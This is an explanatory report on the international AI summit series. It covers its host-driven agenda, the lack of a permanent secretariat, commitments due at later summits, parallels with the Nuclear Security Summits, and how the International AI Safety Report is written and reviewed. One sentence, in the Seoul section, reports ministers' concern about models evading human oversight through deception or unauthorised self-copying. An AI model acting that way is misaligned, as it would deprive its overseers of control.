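# What the AI summits carry from one host to the next in place of a permanent body

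## What is the AI summit series, and what does it lack?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each held one since, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027.

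Countries often hold big diplomatic meetings through an organisation they have created by treaty or agreement, whose staff call the meetings. The yearly UN climate conferences work this way. The AI summits began without such an organisation, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford policy memo that draws on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. Nobody has yet created an organisation to run them.

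A different government hosts each summit and inherits a few things that earlier hosts started: an expert report on the risks of advanced AI, a network of government AI institutes, some safety promises from AI companies, and a habit of meeting between summits.

### Five summits, further and further apart

| Official name | Host | Dates | Main outcome document | Time since the previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
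| AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | – |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | 6½ months |
| AI Action Summit | France (Paris), with India as co-host | 10–11 February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | just under 9 months |
| AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi) | 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 12 months |
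| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 | none yet | 16 months |

The Geneva dates come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), he also named the United Arab Emirates as the 2028 host.

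The gap between the summits' opening days has grown each time, from 202 days to 265, 371 and 490. Size probably explains part of this, since a meeting for 29 delegations takes less preparation than one for ninety. The longer gaps make "by the next summit" a much looser deadline. Companies that made promises in Seoul had under nine months until Paris, while anyone who promised something in New Delhi has sixteen months until Geneva. This matters because Velasco and colleagues credit the regular rhythm of the early summits with turning first discussions into firm commitments. Only the year of the Emirates summit is public, so the trend may not continue. A summit in early 2028 would break it, while one in December 2028 would stretch the gap to about eighteen months.

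### Who signed what

None of the documents is legally binding, so the signatures mostly measure political agreement. They have varied considerably from one summit to the next.

| Document | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (2024, leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
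| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris declaration (2025) | 61 countries and regional blocs | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | yes | yes | yes |

The signatories at Bletchley agreed that the most capable general-purpose models, which they called frontier AI, could cause serious and even catastrophic harm through misuse or accident. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a full list of signatories, including New Zealand, which was added in October 2024.

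The Seoul summit produced two texts because two groups met. A small group of leaders met by video link on the first day and agreed the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from a wider group agreed a longer statement on the second. Velasco and colleagues say that Seoul invited the same 28 participants as Bletchley, but the signatories differ. The Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a page that reproduces all the Seoul texts, shows that the ministers' list lacks Bletchley signatories Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand. Some delegations may have attended without signing.

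The real break came in Paris, where the US and UK refused to sign the summit declaration. *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 signatories and notes that the two countries had different reasons for refusing. The US objected to regulation as such. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, quotes Vice-President JD Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. The British objection was nearly the opposite. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC he found it hard to see which part of the declaration the government disagreed with, and the government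 did sign separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The British refusal is the more telling one for a series without a permanent organisation. Britain started the series, and fifteen months later it declined to sign the main text of the third meeting. It did not have to leave anything to do so, because the series had no membership.

The US and the UK both signed again a year later. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists them among the endorsers, along with China and Russia, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which joined within days. These endorsements don't necessarily mean that the damage in Paris was repaired. The New Delhi text asked for little, so its 91 signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than 29 on a statement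 about catastrophic harm. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster, the countries "took note" of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a voluntary platform for sharing good practice.

### From safety to impact

The summits' official names, listed in the first table, show how the subject changed. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's main focus has largely followed its host's national priorities, with no consistent theme across the series.

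The Bletchley summit was about the safety of frontier AI. The signatories' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them.

In Seoul the Korean and British chairs widened this to three goals, safety, innovation and inclusivity, which the leaders described as interrelated. Safety still came first and got the most space, with six numbered paragraphs in the ministers' statement, compared with four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The ministers were also more specific about some dangers than their colleagues at Bletchley had been. They named models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves without permission.

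France called its summit an "action" summit and ran several tracks, including one on the future of work and another on innovation and culture. AI's energy use came up at a summit for the first time. The French government also sought investors at the summit and announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments. In *Expert Comment*, three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from the earlier emphasis on safety but thought that Paris had missed a chance on global governance.

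India chose the word "impact" for the New Delhi summit and organised it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, AI for science, social empowerment, human capital, and resilient and efficient systems. Only the pillar on secure and trusted AI is close to the subject of the Bletchley summit, AI safety.

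The Swiss have chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva. Their two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. This gives safety more weight than it had in New Delhi, at least on paper. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, has also said that regulation should be minimal to avoid holding back innovation.

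The drift matters for carried deliverables, meaning anything agreed at one summit and due at a later one. The expert report dates from Bletchley, and the institute network and the company promises grew out of Seoul. All three began when safety was the main theme, and then had to fit into an "action" summit and an "impact" summit whose organisers had other things to show.

### What a secretariat does, and who does it here

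A secretariat is the permanent administrative office of an international organisation or a series of meetings. It holds a budget, calls the meetings, prepares the agenda, keeps the record, and checks whether participants did what they promised. Plenty of international groups manage without a full one. The G7 has only a small team that changes with each presidency, but its seven members know each other well. Velasco and colleagues suspect that informal support gets harder to sustain as the number of participants grows, and the AI summits have gone from 29 signatories to 91.

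In the AI series, each summit's host does all of these jobs. Switzerland is the clearest example because its preparations are under way and well documented.

Switzerland's funding for the 2027 summit covers only the Geneva event, and the next host will have to find its own money. In January 2026, *AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Council (the Swiss cabinet), confirmed that the existing Swiss budget would cover the costs, with additional contributions from third parties. In August, the Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimated the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million and gave an assurance that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda.

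The host also calls the meetings and decides whom to invite. The UK invited 28 participants to Bletchley, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris. The Swiss government plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI, whereas heads of state and government attended the summits in France and India. It is also running its own series of preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva".

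The series' dependence on one government is easiest to see in its agenda. The Federal Council set Geneva's priorities at a cabinet meeting on 12 August 2026. A Swiss ministry leads the preparations, and a Swiss delegate, the former CERN director Fabiola Gianotti, coordinates them. Members of the Swiss parliament from all six parliamentary groups then found the plan too modest and filed a motion calling for global AI risks at the centre, more resources, and an explicit goal of verifiable results. They did this in their own parliament because the series has no committee that could have received the motion. It seems to have worked. Gerhard Andrey, one of the sponsors, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* column that after some initial hesitation the Federal Council now recommends accepting the motion. Legislators in the other ninety-odd countries have no comparable way to influence the agenda.

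The summit record is scattered across the websites of several governments. Britain, as chair, wrote the official account of the first meeting, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), which is now labelled as a paper of the 2022 to 2024 Sunak government. The Seoul texts also first appeared on a British site, although Korea was the host. The numbered list of New Delhi endorsers is available on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, and Geneva has its own new site.

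As a result, sources disagree on small facts. CSIS counts 61 signatories in Paris, while Tasioulas and colleagues count 57 states and bodies. The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) dates the New Delhi summit to 16–20 February, but *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from NeGD, the Indian government's e-governance division, gives 18–19 February. Neither discrepancy does any harm by itself, but both are mild examples of the patchy record-keeping and lost knowledge that Velasco and colleagues list among the standard drawbacks of leaving the paperwork to the host.

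Checking promises is the job that least suits a temporary host, because others usually made the promises. In Seoul, for example, ministers planned to work out the level at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They named no office to collect the proposals and no one to follow up on them, so France, as the next host, could decide whether to ask for them.

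Hosts have reduced this problem by working in pairs. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, India co-hosted Paris before holding its own, and Switzerland worked closely with India on its bid. Parmelin has promised "continuity between the two summits and beyond", and the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider says in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that his country will build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. These commitments sound sincere, but they come from a single government. When Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in July 2026, again under the title *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, they still found informal governance, agendas driven by hosts and an ad hoc secretariat, and they judged that this limits the series' long-term effect on policy. Switzerland's turn ends on 22 June 2027, and any files then go to the United Arab Emirates.

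## How can a promise due at the next summit stand in for a permanent office?

The AI summits have partly made up for the lack of a permanent office with promises due at a later summit. In Seoul, for example, AI companies promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks by the Paris summit. No official had the job of following up, but the companies knew that governments and journalists would gather in Paris nine months later and could ask where the plans were.

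### How a due date does the work

When ministers at one summit commission a report for the next, the next host has something ready to present, which helps a government with a few months to fill a programme. The deadline gives the people writing the report a reason to keep working between summits. Those most interested in the subject will be at the next summit and can see whether the report was finished. If ministers then ask for another edition by a new date, the process repeats.

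Officials who ran an earlier series of summits, on nuclear security, described the same effect. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, quotes Gary Samore, who managed those summits during Barack Obama's first term as US president. Samore thought their main value was as an "action forcing event", because leaders wanted to arrive with achievements to display. Tobey, a former US nuclear-security official, explains that many projects were already under way and lacked only final approval, and a summit date helped to get that approval from the bureaucracy. Officials also had to learn the subject to brief their ministers and leaders.

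The pressure in this account comes from presidents and prime ministers who don't want to arrive empty-handed. The Swiss plan to invite mainly ministers to Geneva, so the pressure may well be weaker there.

A promise also has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company kept it, such as a promise to publish a document by a set date rather than one to take safety seriously.

Some researchers wanted to build the AI series around this idea from early on. Before the Seoul summit, *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, argued that the most ambitious goals would take many years and so needed "forward processes" that ran across several summits. It suggested an expert report on AI risks, updated regularly, perhaps once a year, and safety policies that companies would revise and share at each summit. It also suggested that independent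 experts publish a yearly commentary on the companies' reports. This commentary comes closest to what a secretariat would do, since it gives someone the job of judging what the companies submit.

### What the devices replace

The AI summits' devices cover about half of the usual jobs of a secretariat, and none of them completely.

| Job of a secretariat | What does part of it in the AI summits | What is still missing |
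|---|---|---|
| Prepare material for the agenda | International AI Safety Report | any guarantee that the host will use it |
| Keep specialists in contact | the Network of government AI institutes | countries outside the Network |
| Track promises | due dates in the companies' commitments | someone to judge the quality of what arrives |
| Prepare and follow up between summits | intersessional meetings | any duty to hold them |
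| Hold a common budget | nothing | |
| Choose hosts and invite participants | nothing (governments volunteer, and the host invites) | |
| Keep one official record | nothing | |
| Act as a neutral party | nothing | |

A group of experts or officials can do the jobs at the top on its own. The jobs at the bottom need authority over the whole series of summits, which a due date can't create. Velasco and colleagues list neutrality among the main attractions of a formal secretariat, along with a central authority to track commitments from one summit to the next. They also point out that a secretariat can come under the influence of whoever houses it. China, for instance, doesn't belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that would be one obvious home.

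### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest precedent is the four Nuclear Security Summits, which aimed to keep nuclear material away from terrorists and also had no secretariat. The US hosted the first in Washington in 2010, South Korea the second in 2012, the Netherlands the third in 2014, and the US the last in 2016. Obama had announced the idea in a speech in Prague in April 2009, together with a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

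Forty-seven countries came to the first summit. Giving each one ten minutes to speak would have taken about eight hours, so the leaders couldn't negotiate much in the room. Their sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a leader, did most of the work. They were the closest thing the series had to a permanent staff. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, worked on all four summits under four different Belgian leaders.

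The US encouraged every government to bring a "house gift" to the 2010 nuclear security summit, meaning a specific step the country had recently taken or promised to take. Chile, Mexico and Ukraine promised to give up all their highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a bomb. Others promised to ratify treaties, open training centres or give money to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

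From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", which were joint pledges on a single subject such as smuggling. Any participant could start one and look for partners, so baskets were much quicker to agree than the summit communiqués, which needed everyone's consent. In *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016), Cann, Davenport and Parker count 13 baskets in Seoul and 14 in The Hague, with between three and 35 signatories each. More than half of the baskets in The Hague updated earlier ones. In one case the country leading the update hadn't signed the original, so a basket could continue after its first sponsor lost interest.

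The drawback of voluntary baskets is that the countries that matter most can stay out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in 2014 that many countries with large amounts of nuclear material had not joined the key baskets. By early 2016 China and India still hadn't signed any, though both joined one of the most important at the final summit.

Countries then reported on their own progress, though they nearly didn't. At an early planning meeting for the 2012 summit, governments rejected a common template and objected to reporting on promises that weren't legally binding. But more than 90 percent of participants filed a report in 2012 and again in 2014, and Egypt was the only one of the 53 countries that never filed one.

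The reports varied a lot in length and quality, and nobody in the series had the job of comparing them. Two non-profit groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, did so with money from private foundations.

### How many pledges did countries keep?

Several sources have counted the pledges made at the nuclear security summits. In *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2012), Cann, Davenport and Balza checked the 2010 pledges against public documents shortly before the Seoul summit, and the 2016 study revisited them. The White House (2016) published totals for the first three summits. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly reviewed all four in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018).

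| Count | Summits covered | Pledges | Share that countries had carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cann and colleagues, 2012 | 2010 | more than 60 | about 80% by February 2012 |
| Cann and colleagues, 2016 | 2010 | 60 | more than 90% by the March 2012 summit |
| White House, 2016 | 2010, 2012, 2014 | over 260 | over three-quarters |
| Kutchesfahani and colleagues, 2018 | all four | over 935 | no figure |

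These numbers suggest that countries did most of what they had promised, which is impressive for pledges with no legal force. But the counts are rough. Another copy of the same White House fact sheet has "nearly three-quarters" where this one has "over". The official Nuclear Security Summit website gives the 2010 total as more than 70 pledges from 32 countries. Even the careful 2012 study had to start from a list of highlights published by the White House, because most countries' own statements weren't public. The study didn't track the communiqué at all, because it was full of phrases like "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible".

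The total of 935 is more than three times the White House figure, though it covers only one more summit. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted commitments in progress reports and leaders' statements, and didn't work out how many of them countries had kept. In its press release for the study, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018), the Arms Control Association called the commitments "actions" that states had taken. A secretariat would probably have kept one list and avoided this confusion.

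A high success rate also doesn't show how much the summits changed. In 2010 Britain pledged to ratify a treaty against nuclear terrorism that it had already ratified in September 2009, and Chile had shipped out its uranium before the summit opened. Governments chose their own pledges, and presumably chose ones they expected to meet. They mostly left alone the hardest part of the problem, the military stocks, which Tobey estimates at about 83 percent of the material usable in weapons. Some work also slowed. Countries switched nine research reactors away from highly enriched uranium between 2009 and 2014, compared with 18 in the previous five years, although some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert.

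Laura Holgate, the US sherpa for the nuclear security summits, said in a 2011 speech on the website of the U.S. Mission to the United Nations that it would be an overstatement to credit the summits with everything governments had done since 2010. But she thought some of it would not have happened without their "high-level forcing effect". She had an interest in the summits being seen as effective, but her claim fits the evidence reasonably well. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, and Ukraine had given up its highly enriched uranium before the conflict over Crimea broke out.

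### What the nuclear series left behind

The organisers never meant the nuclear summits to be permanent, and by 2016 leaders were tired of them. Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear material, stayed away from the last one. Eight days before that summit opened, the Arms Control Association warned in *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) that the habit of regular pledging was "in danger of being lost".

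The leaders tried to hand their work to others. They agreed on five action plans, with 137 commitments in total, to support the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships. Forty countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group so that the sherpas and other senior officials could keep meeting at least once a year.

This worked only partly. Two years later, in the study by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate wrote that momentum had "certainly slowed" and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. The US had tried hard to get countries to bring deliverables to an IAEA ministerial meeting in December 2016, as they had to the summits, and had largely failed. She noticed that the countries arguing there were essentially the ones that had been most active at the summits. So eight months after the last summit, and without their leaders present,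 the same governments no longer felt much pressure to bring anything. Quarrels over the IAEA's budget and Russian opposition to anything that looked like a legacy of the summits may also have contributed.

The more durable results were backed by a permanent organisation or a treaty. A 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material got enough ratifications to take effect in 2016, and it required a review conference five years later, regardless of leaders' interest. In 2014, Dutch, South Korean and US officials also moved one gift basket into the IAEA's system, which let countries outside the summits join. Even that one attracted little new support after 2016.

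### Four tests of continuity

A deliverable carried from one summit to the next can fail any of four tests, and the nuclear summits provide examples of passing and failing each one.

1. Did it arrive on time? Ukraine promised in 2010 to remove all its highly enriched uranium by the 2012 summit, and it did. Belarus promised to send all of its own to Russia by the same date and then backed out, after shipping more than 84 kilograms.
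2. Did the next host recognise it, by giving it a place in the programme or at least asking for it? South Korea made a review of the 2010 pledges one of the main aims of its summit. The IAEA meeting of December 2016 was the next big gathering after the last summit, and it didn't take up the habit of bringing deliverables.
3. Did someone other than the host own it and pay for it? Canada contributed about $5 million towards replacing and removing Mexico's highly enriched uranium, and the work was complete before the Seoul summit. The American programmes were more exposed, because they relied on the budget of the government that had started the series. Weeks before hosting the final summit, Obama asked Congress for 24 percent less money for nuclear security cooperation than it had approved the year before.
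4. Did it set the following summit a new task? Countries updating their gift baskets in The Hague reported on what they had done since 2012 and promised further steps by 2016. Chile's uranium removal was a complete success and set no such task, because there was nothing left to remove.

The Chilean case shows that a promise can be worth keeping and still do nothing to keep a series of summits going. I expect ownership to matter most when a new host has other priorities, because a product with its own staff and money can at least continue until a more supportive host takes over.

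### Where the comparison breaks down

Tobey thinks the nuclear pledges worked because the countries' interests were "coincident, not competitive". A country that guards its uranium better is safer even if no one else does the same, and it loses very little by going first. He contrasts this with arms control, trade and carbon emissions, where a country that acts alone can put itself at a disadvantage. Promises by AI companies look more like these cases, because a company that holds back a model over its risks may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. An expert report doesn't put anyone at a competitive disadvantage, so the nuclear precedent is a better guide to the International AI Safety Report than to the company promises.

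The nuclear pledges were also easier to check. Once the uranium had left a country, the pledge to remove it was met, whereas a company can publish a safety plan on time and later weaken it.

The nuclear series faced fewer political difficulties. The US started it, hosted it twice and pushed it throughout, under the same president. Its agenda grew only slightly, to include radioactive sources and nuclear safety. The AI summits have changed theme with each host, and even Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris. It would also be harder to find another body to take over if the AI series ended. The nuclear leaders could turn to the IAEA, but Velasco and colleagues know of no other forum devoted specifically to the most capable AI systems.

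The AI summits have an advantage over the nuclear summits because they have no planned end. Countries making pledges at the 2016 nuclear summit knew it was the last, so they would not have to answer for them at another. Hosts are named for the 2027 and 2028 AI summits, so a promise made in Geneva can still be due at the next one.

### Is a due date enough?

The best-known argument for relying on due dates comes from Velasco and colleagues. They count the ability to meet regularly "without a formal framework" as one of the AI summits' strengths, and describe the summits as a "forcing function" that made companies give safety higher priority. They think the summits also gave companies' safety teams more influence. In their view, the loose format initially won over governments because each host could shape the event to suit itself. A permanent office would require long negotiations over money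 and rules, and governments would have to give up some control.

The Council on Foreign Relations sees the nuclear summits as part of a wider move from formal institutions to informal groups that countries can opt into, and notes that an international health initiative, the Global Health Security Agenda, borrowed the gift basket. Climate negotiators also adopted voluntary national pledges at the 2015 Paris conference, with a plan to build on them every five years. However, their process already had a permanent mandate to meet, and they added a detailed system of monitoring and reporting, so they evidently didn't think a date alone would be enough.

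The Oxford memo also has little evidence on the most important point here, whether a new host can take over without a British co-chair. It dates from January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, when that hadn't yet happened. Henry de Zoete, one of its main authors, had led the British work on the first two summits, so he knew them well but wasn't a neutral judge. Although the memo strongly supports the rhythm of summits, it also warns that later hosts might not share the early hosts' expertise in AI safety, and it recommends a small semi-permanent team to support the hosts.

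The main argument against relying on summit deadlines is that they only bind if the next host cares about them. If the host never asks for the promised work, whoever promised it can miss the date with few consequences, and others will notice. Garfinkel and colleagues expect participants to copy each other's level of effort. They expect rising ambition to spread this way, but a few governments or companies that start treating the summits as a formality could also lead the rest to do less.

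Outside groups did much of the checking on whether promises made at the nuclear summits were kept, and they could do the same for AI as long as the promises are public and specific. Unlike the host, though, they can't call a late company or government onto the programme and make it explain itself in front of the others.

The nuclear summits can't show whether a promise due at the next summit can replace a permanent office, because the US backed all of them and no host had a reason to let the pledges lapse. The AI summits are a harder test because their theme changed in Paris and New Delhi.

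## How is the International AI Safety Report produced from one summit to the next?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to reduce the risks. The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to it in November 2023, and it has since appeared as an interim version, two full editions and two short updates.

### The commission at Bletchley Park

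Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed the report about a week before the first summit. He took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that sums up climate science for governments every few years. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), every country at the summit promised to nominate experts. Sunak also announced the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

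The UK government published the terms the same day in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio's team had to summarise the best existing research on frontier AI and identify where more was needed, without doing new research or making recommendations on policy or regulation. The team had to publish before the next AI Safety Summit, and Britain would set up a secretariat to support the work.

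The ban on recommendations probably made the report easier to agree to. China, the EU and the US regulate AI very differently, and none of them had to worry that Bengio would recommend changes to its laws. But the ban also leaves ministers who receive the report at a summit with no proposal to adopt or reject.

Every edition since has kept to this rule, though it leaves the writers some discretion. More than a third of the main text of the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is about managing risks, and a detailed description of a safety practice can read a lot like advice to adopt it.

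The commission covered only one report. The governments wanted to keep their understanding up to date as AI improved, but they set no date for a second report and named nobody to produce it.

### Two versions of the first report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) followed in February 2024 with detailed rules for producing the report. Officials planned to publish the first report twice, in the second and fourth quarters of 2024, with the second version building on the first.

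The Seoul version was probably interim because the summit opened less than four months after the rules came out, which left little time to recruit writers, review a fast-moving field and consult 32 nominees. An interim version let the team meet the date set at Bletchley Park and gave other experts a draft to criticise. Bengio welcomed feedback in his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and called the interim version "only the beginning of a journey".

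The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues) came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. It reports 75 contributing experts and covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.

The full version followed on 29 January 2025. It had 96 authors and 298 pages, according to the compliance news service Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The secretariat organised a review by companies and civil-society groups, and the OECD joined the EU and the UN on the panel of nominees that advised Bengio. The report covered only general-purpose AI, including what it can do, what risks come with it and what techniques can reduce them. It also used more recent evidence, including on AI agents, which are systems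 that pursue a goal with little human help.

The full report came out about a month after the deadline in its own rules, which was the end of 2024, but 12 days before the Paris summit, where Bengio's team presented it. The summit date seems to have mattered more than the deadline.

The report's early documents have several names. The "State of the Science" report became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, and the interim version had a slightly different title. The present name dates from January 2025.

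### Yearly editions and shorter updates

Bengio's team planned the next edition from February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, until July. The team then published two Key Updates, which are short reports on a single topic, before the second full edition came out in February 2026.

| Publication | Date | Next summit | Contributors | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, later that month | 75 | shorter first version |
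| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 12 days later | 96 | 298 pages |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New Delhi, 4 months later | – | short |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | New Delhi, about 3 months later | – | short |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 13 days later | over 100 | 220 pages |

The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. Its date comes from an encyclopedia article, *International AI Safety Report*. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

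The first full edition was already out of date when it appeared, which shows why the updates are needed. The writing was finished in December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on one reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had thought was out of reach until recently.

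An update published between editions can fill this kind of gap within months, and it gives the team something to publish when summits are far apart. Neither update was due at a summit, and no host had commissioned either one.

The second full edition is shorter than the first, although it covers another year of research and cites 1,451 references, by the count in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) from the British think tank BISI. The main reason is that Bengio narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition had also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. According to the second edition, the change followed wide consultation and was meant to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which covers these broader concerns.

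This brought the report closer to what governments had originally asked for. The Bletchley commission called for a "narrowly defined scope" centred on frontier models, and the 2025 edition had gone well beyond it. The new edition also added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies expert predictions, to describe the range of possible futures more specifically.

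The first test of continuity is whether the report arrives on time, and it did for the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits, though with little time to spare. An official who received a 298-page report 12 days before a summit couldn't have made much use of it in preparing for the negotiations, unless their country's nominee had already passed on what was in the drafts.

As of early October 2026, the February 2026 edition is the latest, and there is no public sign of a third full edition or of new Key Updates this autumn. If the team keeps publishing yearly, a third edition would come out in early 2027, more than four months before the Geneva summit in June. If it aims for the summit instead, the gap between editions would grow to about 16 months, a long time in this field.

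The last edition took about a year from the start of planning to publication. At that pace, planning for a third edition due just before Geneva would need to have started around the middle of 2026, so the lack of an announcement isn't alarming yet, but little time remains. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the UN panel plans its own comprehensive report for 2027. Bengio co-chairs that panel as well.

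### Who writes the report, and who can change it

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio, as chair, decides the report's scope, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and settles the final wording. The names of all contributors are published.

The rest of the team has changed more than the chair. The 2026 edition had two new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Daniel Privitera, the first-named author of the interim report, stayed on to advise the chair during the planning phase and then became a consultant to the team. Three chapter leads and about 28 other writers, mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes, worked under the lead writers.

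The 2024 rules call for experts with a breadth of views, and the list of 24 senior advisers suggests that Bengio took this seriously. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings.

#### Review

The 2026 edition went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts in their own subjects. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the senior advisers, the panel of country nominees, 18 companies and about 30 civil-society organisations. The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

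The companies that commented on the first full edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build many of the models that the report assesses. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of that edition. That is a little too strong, because companies and government nominees both commented on it and could argue for changes, though they couldn't insist on them.

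Two research organisations, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, each had a staff member on the 2026 writing team and were also listed as civil-society reviewers. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the report includes both lists, so anyone can check for them.

#### The panel of country nominees

Governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley Park can nominate one member, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN. Under the rules, the panel should meet at least twice during the writing of each report, and its membership should be reconsidered after each summit. Members are also responsible for promoting the findings at home.

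Governments have interpreted "expert" broadly. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of panel members from July 2025 includes professors and science advisers, but also civil servants, lawyers and a senior Sony executive, whom Japan nominated. Two places were empty because Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. Australia had chosen Bronwyn Fox, a university professor, for the first full edition and later chose Liming Zhu of its national science agency for the second, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

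China has stayed on the panel throughout, even though it didn't sign either of the Seoul texts. It nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for the first full edition, and it is on the 2026 panel too. Two senior advisers to the 2026 edition work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

The US, by contrast, dropped off the panel. Its nominee in July 2025 was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The panel had 30 countries in the Second Key Update of November 2025 but 29 in the final report of February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). The US is the only country on the July list that is missing from the final report's panel. The report was still published, and American experts, many of whom work at US universities, remained on the writing team.

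#### Disagreement

One country can leave without much disruption because of the rules for settling disputes. The chair and the secretariat first try to get the panel members to agree on the content. If the members can't agree, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

The IPCC, which inspired the report, gives governments much more control. Their delegates go through its summaries for policymakers line by line and must agree on the wording. This is slow and gives reluctant governments a chance to weaken the text, but afterwards no government can easily claim to disagree with it.

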